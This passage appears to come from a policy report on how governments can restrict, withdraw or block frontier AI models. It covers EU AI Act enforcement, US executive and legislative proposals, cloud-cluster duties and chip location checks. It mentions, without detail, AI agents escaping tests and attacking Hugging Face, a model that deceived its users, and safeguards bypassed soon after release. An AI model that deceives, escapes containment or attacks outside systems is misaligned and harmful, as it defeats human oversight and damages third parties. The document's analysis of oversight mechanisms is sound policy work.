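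These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that for models already on the market by then, enforcement starts only in August 2027. This delay matters less each month, since the leading developers have replaced most of those models.

### The code of practice and the decision to proceed

Much of the practical detail is in a code of practice for general-purpose models, published on July 10, 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is the closest the EU's rules for frontier models come to requiring an off-switch.

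A signatory to this chapter writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers and explains which tiers are acceptable and why. The signatory then assesses each model against those tiers, with a margin for errors in the tests, and reports the results to the AI Office. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risks, by adding safeguards or by restricting, withholding or withdrawing the model, and then assess the model again.

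This promise applies even when a developer is racing careless rivals. Anthropic signed the code in the summer of 2025, months before it dropped its own general promise to pause. The two steps are compatible only because each signatory decides which risks are acceptable. A developer could keep its promise by changing which risks it accepts, as it could under the Seoul commitments, but the code requires it to explain the change to an authority that can test the model and impose fines.

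The code is also broader than some companies' own rules. It treats deception as a possible source of loss of control, while OpenAI's written thresholds do not cover deception, even though it was one of the reasons the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Klarvo, which publishes compliance guidance, counts 26 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

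Meta must still meet the duties in Article 55, but it has to show compliance by other means. Signatories can point to the code as evidence, since the Commission and the member states have assessed it as adequate. The European Parliament and Council describe the legal effect of such codes as "limited", and following one does not create a presumption that a company has obeyed the law. In July 2026 they also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity through an implementing act, which could have extended the code to companies that had not signed it.

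The code matters mainly in enforcement. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing might lower the fine for a company that tried to comply, but a broken commitment would give the Commission evidence that the company knew what it should have done.

### From a question to a withdrawal

The Commission's powers over a model become more intrusive from one article to the next. The Commission usually has to give reasons, but it does not have to use the powers in order.

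| Step | What the Commission needs | Main procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | A need to check whether the developer is complying | Written request with its purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Consult a board of member states' representatives, then specify the access required |
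| Require risk measures (Article 93) | An evaluation raising "serious and substantiated concern" about an EU-wide risk | Optional dialogue, in which the developer can offer binding commitments |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | A judgement that this is "necessary and appropriate" | Same as for risk measures |
| Order interim measures (2026 procedural regulation) | Urgent risk of serious damage, and a violation that appears likely at first sight | Commission decision before formal proceedings open |
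| Impose a fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent violation | Preliminary findings, at least 21 days for a reply, then a decision |

Article 91 of the Act lets the European Commission request a developer's required documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A false or incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine. A formal request is therefore more useful than a voluntary disclosure like OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, in which the company chose what to include.

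*Article 92*, in the same edition, lets the AI Office examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows examiners as much access as any of the developer's employees has, which can include the weights, the source code and the machines that run the model. The Commission may also require the developer to turn off logging that would reveal what the examiners are doing. METR's investigators had no comparable powers at OpenAI.

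*Article 93* oddly sets a looser test for a harsher measure. The European Commission can require a safeguard only after a completed evaluation has raised serious concern, but it can restrict or withdraw a model if it finds this "necessary and appropriate". In practice, a court would probably expect strong evidence before it let the Commission take a leading product off the market.

Article 93 uses the word "request" for these measures, but a company that ignores a request can be fined, so the request is effectively an order. The order is also narrower than a shutdown, because withdrawing a model under the Act means no longer offering it on the European market. The developer could still train the model, use it internally and sell it elsewhere. The Commission could try to regulate internal use by requiring risk measures, but it would first have to complete an evaluation.

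### How long it would take in an emergency

The Commission sets most of the deadlines itself. It might, for example, give a developer two weeks to supply information and then spend four weeks on an evaluation. The developer would normally have at least ten working days to comment before a restriction took effect. The process would then normally take at least eight weeks, whereas the agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours.

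There are two faster routes. *Article 94*, an annotated text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that developers have the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance rules. Those rules let an authority act before hearing the company in urgent cases, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. Such a hearing and review are close to what the June order against Anthropic lacked.

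The other route is an interim measure, which can include keeping a model off the market. Nothing in the regulation prevents the Commission from ordering one within a day. But the Commission must find, at least provisionally, that the developer has broken the Act, so the power would not apply to a dangerous model whose developer had complied with the law. The regulation sets no expiry date for interim measures, a fault it shares with the AI Kill Switch Act.

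A court might also strike down the power. The Act does not mention it, and authorises the Commission only to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that suspending a product is a new power that only the EU's legislature can grant. The regulation also provides for interim measures "before opening proceedings". Read literally, this wording means the Commission would lose its quickest tool once it opened a formal investigation, though it would keep its powers under Article 93.

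### The size of the fines

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a larger company, the maximum fine equals about 11 days of the previous year's revenue, or less than four days at the current rate if revenue has since tripled.

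A developer ordered to withdraw its model would compare that fine with the sales it stood to lose. If a fifth of its revenue came from the EU, the maximum fine would equal about 55 days of European sales. A company that expected a longer suspension might do better to pay the fine and keep the model on the market, if it thought the Commission would fine it only once. The AI Act does not clearly allow daily penalties against a model's developer. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for setting the amount, but lists only fines among the penalties the Commission may impose.

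The EU closed that gap for a related group of products. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office supervises most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It can inspect premises in the EU, question staff, and impose daily penalties for noncompliance of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover. Until the high-risk rules take effect, however, the Office has few duties to enforce with these stronger powers, mainly bans on certain practices and transparency rules. It would make sense to allow daily penalties for defying an order about a model too.

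### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026. On July 31, two days before the powers took effect, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

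The Commission's next known step was to send both companies requests for information through its AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed the requests in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report, records that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". They therefore covered how the companies manage risk in general, not only what had happened in July.

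On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Officials also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected EU-based organisations, which would help them argue that the risk was EU-wide.

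The Commission would use a formal investigation to decide whether to impose a fine, and it can close the investigation without imposing one. The investigation itself would not restrict any model. The Commission has not publicly used its powers to evaluate a model under Article 92 or to withdraw one under Article 93.

News of the requests came twelve weeks after OpenAI's July 21 admission, and more than seven weeks after that, the Commission was still reading the answers. That is slow even for an investigation, but it is weak evidence of how the Commission would act in an emergency, because OpenAI had shut down its research model before the powers took effect and the Commission had no running system to stop.

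The timing of the Hugging Face breach may cause another difficulty. It took place in July, when the duties in Article 55 applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish it for conduct that carried no fine at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's risk management was still deficient after August 2.

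### Does the research exemption cover a test that escapes?

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents at all, because they occurred during tests. Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or enters service, and the definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research before release.

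OpenAI's position is strongest for the research model that most of its agents used, because the company never meant to release it. The exemption lets developers experiment without first completing the paperwork for a commercial product, and a model that never leaves the laboratory would normally pose little danger to the public. The lawmakers seem not to have considered that a model could leave the laboratory on its own during an experiment.

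The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, with the aim of collecting data. The accidental attack on Hugging Face fits that definition poorly, even though it involved the company's live systems.

The Commission has a better argument if a model was already on sale. The exemption covers work before release, and Article 55 requires the developer of a released model to deal with risks from its "development" as well as its use. If any of the agents ran on models already available in Europe, the companies could not easily claim that further tests of those models were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

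Everyday internal use is also less shielded from the AI Act than testing is. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal use can be exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk. The law could therefore cover the agents that a developer uses to write its own code. A developer would reply that a one-off test does not put a system into service, and that machines in California are outside the EU.

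Under the current text, the Commission probably has a reasonable case about released models but a weak one about the research model. The EU could fix this by ending the exemption once a model affects anything outside the developer's own systems. Congress could fix the exclusion in the AI Kill Switch Act in much the same way.

### Expertise, secrecy and distance

The AI Office reported having more than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on matters other than model safety. Investigating even part of one incident can occupy several specialists, as METR's inquiry did. The Commission can hire outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with a developer in the previous 12 months. The people who know these systems best, such as the assessors now working inside OpenAI, may therefore have trouble showing that they are independent. The rule is still worth keeping, because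 evaluators who depend on developers for work have a reason to be lenient with them.

Developers worry more about the access. Someone could steal a copy of the weights held at a government office or an expert's laboratory, and switching off logs could make a theft harder to notice. The law firm CMS drew attention to the breadth of the access powers and the tightly structured rights of defence in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). For instance, a company's written reply to preliminary findings may not exceed 50 pages, though the company can attach annexes. The regulation addresses some of these concerns by limiting access to what suits the purpose of the evaluation and requiring experts to follow security protocols. Examining the weights on the developer's own machines would remove much of the remaining risk.

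The general complaint that the rules are burdensome is weaker for frontier developers than for other companies. Few developers train models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and most of the leading ones had already promised to test for severe risks. In July 2026, the EU postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, which affect many more businesses, but left the main duties for frontier models in place.

The Act's geographic reach is a more serious limit. Under Article 2, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to developers that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. Fines based on worldwide turnover give the Commission leverage over a company in San Francisco. But a developer that offers nothing in the EU can ignore the Act, and its AI agents could still attack a European company over the internet.

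A withdrawal would also be easier to limit to one region than the American order was to limit to foreigners, because developers already decide country by country where to offer a product. If the Commission withdrew a model because criminals were misusing it, European users would lose access while criminals elsewhere kept it. A withdrawal would protect Europeans much better from a model that gave its users dangerous advice. The Commission would need the developer, or a government with authority over the machines, to switch off a model that was attacking outside systems.

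## Blocking a model before release: reviews, licences and court orders

Most of the powers described so far apply to models that people already use. A government can also review a model before release and block it. Nobody outside the developer depends on an unreleased model, so blocking it reduces sales and delays its benefits but doesn't disrupt services such as hospitals. Officials also don't have to detect an incident, because the developer submits the model to them. But they have to judge it from tests, with no record of real use. A ban on release also doesn't stop the developer from running the model internally, which it may already be doing.

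A licensing law requires developers to get approval before they release a model, unlike a shutdown law, which lets a model stay on the market until someone objects. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something close to licensing in 2025. Their bill would require developers above a compute threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Trump administration chose a voluntary review instead.

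### The thirty-day review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that he had rejected an earlier draft hours before a planned signing on May 21, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Tillipman (2026) explains in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the final version cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30.

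The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and officials choose together. The order doesn't authorise anyone to refuse a release, and it expressly disclaims any mandatory licence or preclearance.

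The 30 days therefore come before release to selected partners, not before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners' early access can last, so a model could remain limited to them indefinitely. The test also covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model for review.

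Tillipman notes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already completed more than 40 assessments of models under public agreements with developers. She thinks it was a mistake to give the main decision to the NSA. She proposes that the centre publish a common method and let accredited outsiders do much of the testing, with the NSA supplying classified information about threats.

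The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. IAPP reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right have asked for its release, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers who knew them could train their models to pass. Hiding the rules is much harder to justify, because a developer that has not seen them cannot know what to fix, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

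### GPT-5.6 and the claim of licensing in practice

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic and before the framework was due. At the government's request, it limited the model to a small group of partners and told officials who those partners were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

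The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a developer has strong reasons to treat a request as an instruction. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day of the preview, and added that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration.

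Tillipman describes a slower route to the same result, through government purchasing. An agency could favour bidders whose models have gone through the review, and later make the review a condition of the contract. Contractors would pass the condition on to their suppliers, so it could reach a developer that sells nothing to the government directly. Federal cloud security rules developed this way. They began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and were later written into law.

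BGR disagrees, arguing that the order imposes no new mandatory rules and that a voluntary framework is a workable start. The law firm Linklaters considered the order friendlier to industry than the leaked drafts. Just Security adds that a compulsory permit would need a statute, that the order invokes none, and that courts would quickly block a permit requirement that lacked one. Companies also have reasons to take part, such as influence over the terms and an advantage over smaller rivals.

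These views conflict less than they seem to. The order creates no licence in law, but in practice OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request and waited for approval, as it would under a licence. One launch is limited evidence, though, and no leading developer is known to have refused such a request since June. The arrangement also has no published standard, deadline for the final decision or right of appeal, which are the usual safeguards of a licensing system.

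### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and no action since the House sent the bill to committee that day.

The sponsors' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a House bill, lets a developer release a model without prior approval once it publishes a report on the model's risks and tests. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years must also hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier reports at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are good enough for the models' benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. That comparison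 is difficult because the verifier would have to weigh benefits such as faster medical research against a small chance of mass death.

A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

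| Stage | What the Secretary needs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | A preliminary determination; notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time | Up to 45 days |
| Hearing, if the company asks within 10 days | "Adequate evidence", with the burden on the Secretary | Decision within 30 days of the request |
| Final order | A written finding with facts and reasons | 90 days |
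| Renewal | A new finding based on current facts | Up to 90 days each time |

Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not require. Wilful violators face fines and up to ten years in prison, so executives could not treat violations as a business expense.

Judicial review is the bill's weak point. A court can review a provisional order on ordinary grounds only after the Secretary issues a final one. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and a provisional order of that length with no final order to follow might never come before a judge. The company could have a hearing, but the Secretary may appoint the hearing officer.

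The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage another improvised use of export law but might not prevent one, because officials could give a different reason, such as the fear of foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited in June.

### Federal override of state laws

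In return for these duties, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the result as "a single, clear national standard".

The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call (2026) that the draft would turn the existing minimum into "a federal ceiling".

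The July bill addresses part of this objection. It leaves general laws in force, so California could still sue OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. A state could probably still enact SB 1047's duty to keep an off-switch, which falls outside the three areas, but not its audits. The federal deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, much shorter than California's usual 15 days. But the override has no expiry date, and Commerce may raise the bill's size thresholds but not lower them. If small models became dangerous, states could not regulate them in those three areas without Congress's permission.

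### Anthropic's leaked draft

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported in June 2026 that the company had called for governments to be able to block dangerous releases. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. The bill would allow a model to be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk, with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

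The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, who would rule "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators would certify themselves, with no government standards. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Bullock expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

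Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make a court order harder to get than it is today.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He promised to revise the section on state law and said states should keep a role in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government must be able to remove a model first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes cannot be undone.

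Anthropic has good reason to want an independent judge after its treatment in 2026, but the draft bill would protect the company less than it seems to. Cimino said the bill would not replace export controls, so a future Secretary who expected to lose in court could instead send another letter like Lutnick's.

### Amodei's outline

A month after the leak, Amodei set out a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

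The wait would apply to a model's use inside the company. If a developer produced a much stronger model every six months, the wait would take up a third to a half of the interval. That might be enough time to find out that the model deceives its users, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, before it has shaped its successor. Congress would still have to define "much stronger" and decide how much evidence officials need to block a training run. Officials would have no finished model to test at that point, so they would have to rely on forecasts and the behaviour of earlier models.

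| | Who tests | Who can say no | What they must show | Before a final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | Nobody, formally | No published standard | The developer may wait voluntarily |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | A provisional order can stop the model |
| Anthropic's October draft | Self-certified evaluators | A federal judge | Imminent catastrophic risk, weighed against the harm of a block | The model stays available until the judge acts |
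| Amodei's November outline | Outside evaluators, some inside the company | The government, for training | Risky training, still to be defined | A wait before the model helps build the next |

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. The charge has some merit, because leading developers already host outside evaluators and can afford more, while a newcomer would have to start from nothing. But the waiting period would most hurt whichever company had the strongest model, which in November was arguably Anthropic. Safety advocates, by contrast, complained that the October draft was too weak. Both criticisms could be right, since a rule can burden newcomers and still fail to stop a dangerous model.

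In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on preparing society than on controlling models. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. On this view, holding back a model that is good at hacking is useful mainly if others repair their software in the meantime, particularly when open models are only months behind. The executive order's early access for trusted partners could serve that purpose. Hugging Face contained the July attack itself, which also supports the argument. Resilience is a weaker defence against biological weapons, because protecting a population takes longer than patching a server.

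### Speech, fair process and delegated power

Any power to block a release in the United States also has to satisfy the Constitution. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", orders that stop speech before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go promptly to court and carry the burden of proof.

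Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. A federal appeals panel treated encryption source code as expression in 1999, though the court later withdrew the opinion. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The government can argue that it is regulating a model's capabilities, such as breaking into a computer, rather than any message.

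If a court applied *Freedman*, Anthropic's draft would fare best because a judge decides from the start. The FRONTIER Act's unreviewable provisional orders would be vulnerable. The bill preserves claims that the procedure itself is unconstitutional, but does not clearly preserve a claim that a particular order punished a company for its opinions. Judge Rita Lin found that kind of retaliation in the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. Calling a scheme voluntary doesn't remove the problem, because the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech. But a developer would have to prove the threat, and few would want to sue the government that reviews their next model.

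Due process normally requires notice and a hearing before the government takes property or a business, but in a real emergency the hearing can come afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago did not have to give an owner a hearing before destroying food the city considered spoiled. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern. The executive order creates no enforceable rights, and a developer has no guaranteed way to challenge the NSA's classified threshold.

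The last issue is delegation. Congress can let an agency decide when to block a model, but it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have rarely struck down a law for lacking one, and the numerical thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would probably satisfy the requirement. A power to stop "risky" training, with no further criteria, would be easier to challenge. The executive order has a more basic weakness, since a president cannot create a compulsory licence without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

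### A model that passes its tests and then fails

A hosted model can pass every test and still have its safeguards bypassed two days after release, much as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Even careful reviewers will miss some flaws that users find soon after release. If a flaw takes 10,000 hours of probing to find on average, a team of 20 people working eight hours a day for 30 days puts in 4,800 hours and has about a 38 percent chance of finding it. Ten thousand users who each probe the model for an hour on its first day have about a 63 percent chance.

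Under the executive order, the review would already be over. Officials could ask the developer to withdraw the model, but the order gives them no power to require it. They might use export law again.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this case best. Once the verifier decided that its earlier finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a new report to the company and the government. If the weakness created an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could limit the ban to certain uses or to the period when a specified safeguard was missing, so Commerce would not have to cut off everyone. If the flaw was as minor as Anthropic maintained in June, the Secretary would have no lawful basis for an order. Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same would carry limited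 weight under the bill, because the exclusion for publicly available information applies only if the information is also available from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to take its evidence to a judge, and the model would stay online until the judge acted. That would be good if the weakness were trivial but dangerous if it were serious, unless the court could rule within hours. Amodei's power to block training could not stop a model that had already been trained. His evaluators inside the company might find the flaw sooner, but stopping the model after release would require a separate power.

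## Control through computing power: clusters, clouds and chips

If a developer cannot or will not stop its model, the company that supplies the computing power may be able to. Governments can try to control that supply through the operators of computing clusters, the cloud services that rent machines to customers, and the chips.

Computing power is easier to control than software because it depends on physical chips that officials can count and few companies make. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips in 2023. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, imply that at the end of 2025 the world had computing power equivalent to about 22 million H100s, widely used AI chips from the American company Nvidia. Large training runs are also hard to hide because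 they use a great deal of electricity and their chips must be in one place or closely linked.

### What SB 1047 asked of cluster operators

Section 22604 of SB 1047, as passed by the California Legislature in 2024, applied to anyone operating a large computing cluster, though the bill's best-known duties fell on developers. The cluster's machines had to be connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second and have a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster with that minimum capacity would finish a training run at the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 11.6 days at full use, or 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent.

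| Rated speed (operations per second) | Approximate number of H100s | Time for 10²⁶ operations at full use | Time at 40% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ (SB 1047's cluster threshold) | 50,000 | 11.6 days | 29 days |
| 5×10¹⁹ | 25,000 | 23 days | 58 days |
| 10¹⁹ | 5,000 | 116 days | 289 days |
| 1.5×10¹⁸ (US export rule of November 2026) | 760 | 2.1 years | 5.3 years |

The operator's duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to repeat these checks for returning customers, log when and from which internet addresses they connected, and keep records for seven years in case the Attorney General asked for them. It also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer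 was using to train or run models.

This would have given someone other than the developer a way to stop a model. It would also have helped when a firm licensed closed weights and ran them on rented machines, a case the developer's own shutdown duty might not have covered. But the bill did not specify when an operator should use the switch, or at whose request. Nor did it require operators to report a suspicious customer unless the Attorney General asked for records.

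The thresholds left gaps too. A cluster with half the threshold's rated speed could train a covered model in about two months, yet its operator would have had no duties. For larger clusters, the bill did not say how quickly a customer had to be able to train a covered model for its resources to count as "sufficient". Someone renting 5,000 chips could in theory finish one in 289 days, and operators would have had to guess whether that counted.

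The maximum fine was $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a total of up to $10 million for related violations. Unlike the main penalty for developers, it did not depend on any harm or imminent threat, but it was tiny for a large operator. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting out 50,000 chips would bring in $100,000 an hour, so the maximum first fine equalled half an hour's revenue. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction, which was probably the more serious threat. Newsom vetoed the bill, so these duties never took effect.

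### Checks on cloud customers

Three months after the veto, five US senators introduced a federal bill with the same cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud providers. Its definition of a data centre covered only machines in one place, so it would have been easier than under SB 1047 to avoid the threshold by spreading them out. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

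Customer checks have since advanced mainly through export law, with the aim of keeping advanced computing power from China. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists customer checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions. That month, the House passed its bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

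However, a Chinese company could use chips without importing them by renting them in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), partly addressed this in guidance in May. BIS (2026) said that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies even outside China, but that legitimate data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had.

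### The November rule on remote use

A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after buying the chips.

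The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. For 8-bit operations, this is 1.5×10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 760 H100s. As the table shows, such a cluster would need more than five years to train a model using 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore applies far beyond frontier training, including to many companies that only want to run finished models.

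Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is strong leverage over an operator that needs new chips every year, but it works slowly because the operator's existing chips keep running. The rule provides no way to stop those chips in an emergency.

The rule also depends on where a customer is headquartered, not on what its model does. A Chinese company training a harmless translation model could need a licensed data centre, while the rule would not affect an American company whose agents had escaped. As a precedent for a shutdown law, the rule mainly shows that the US government can impose conditions on foreign cloud operators by controlling their supply of American chips.

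In the same rule, BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including an export classification for the weights of certain AI models. The department had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. US policy has moved from a standing control on weights towards controlling hardware, though officials can still send a company a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

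### How a chip could show where it is

Hardware-enabled controls are features built into a chip that report its location or limit what it can be used for. Location checks are the most developed. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading method, in which a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Satellite positioning would not work as well, because its signals are too weak inside data centres and are easy to fake.

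The method relies on the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply after four milliseconds. The signal spent at most two milliseconds travelling in each direction, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The proof of identity is weaker, because if someone extracted the chip's secret key, another machine near the server could answer in its place.

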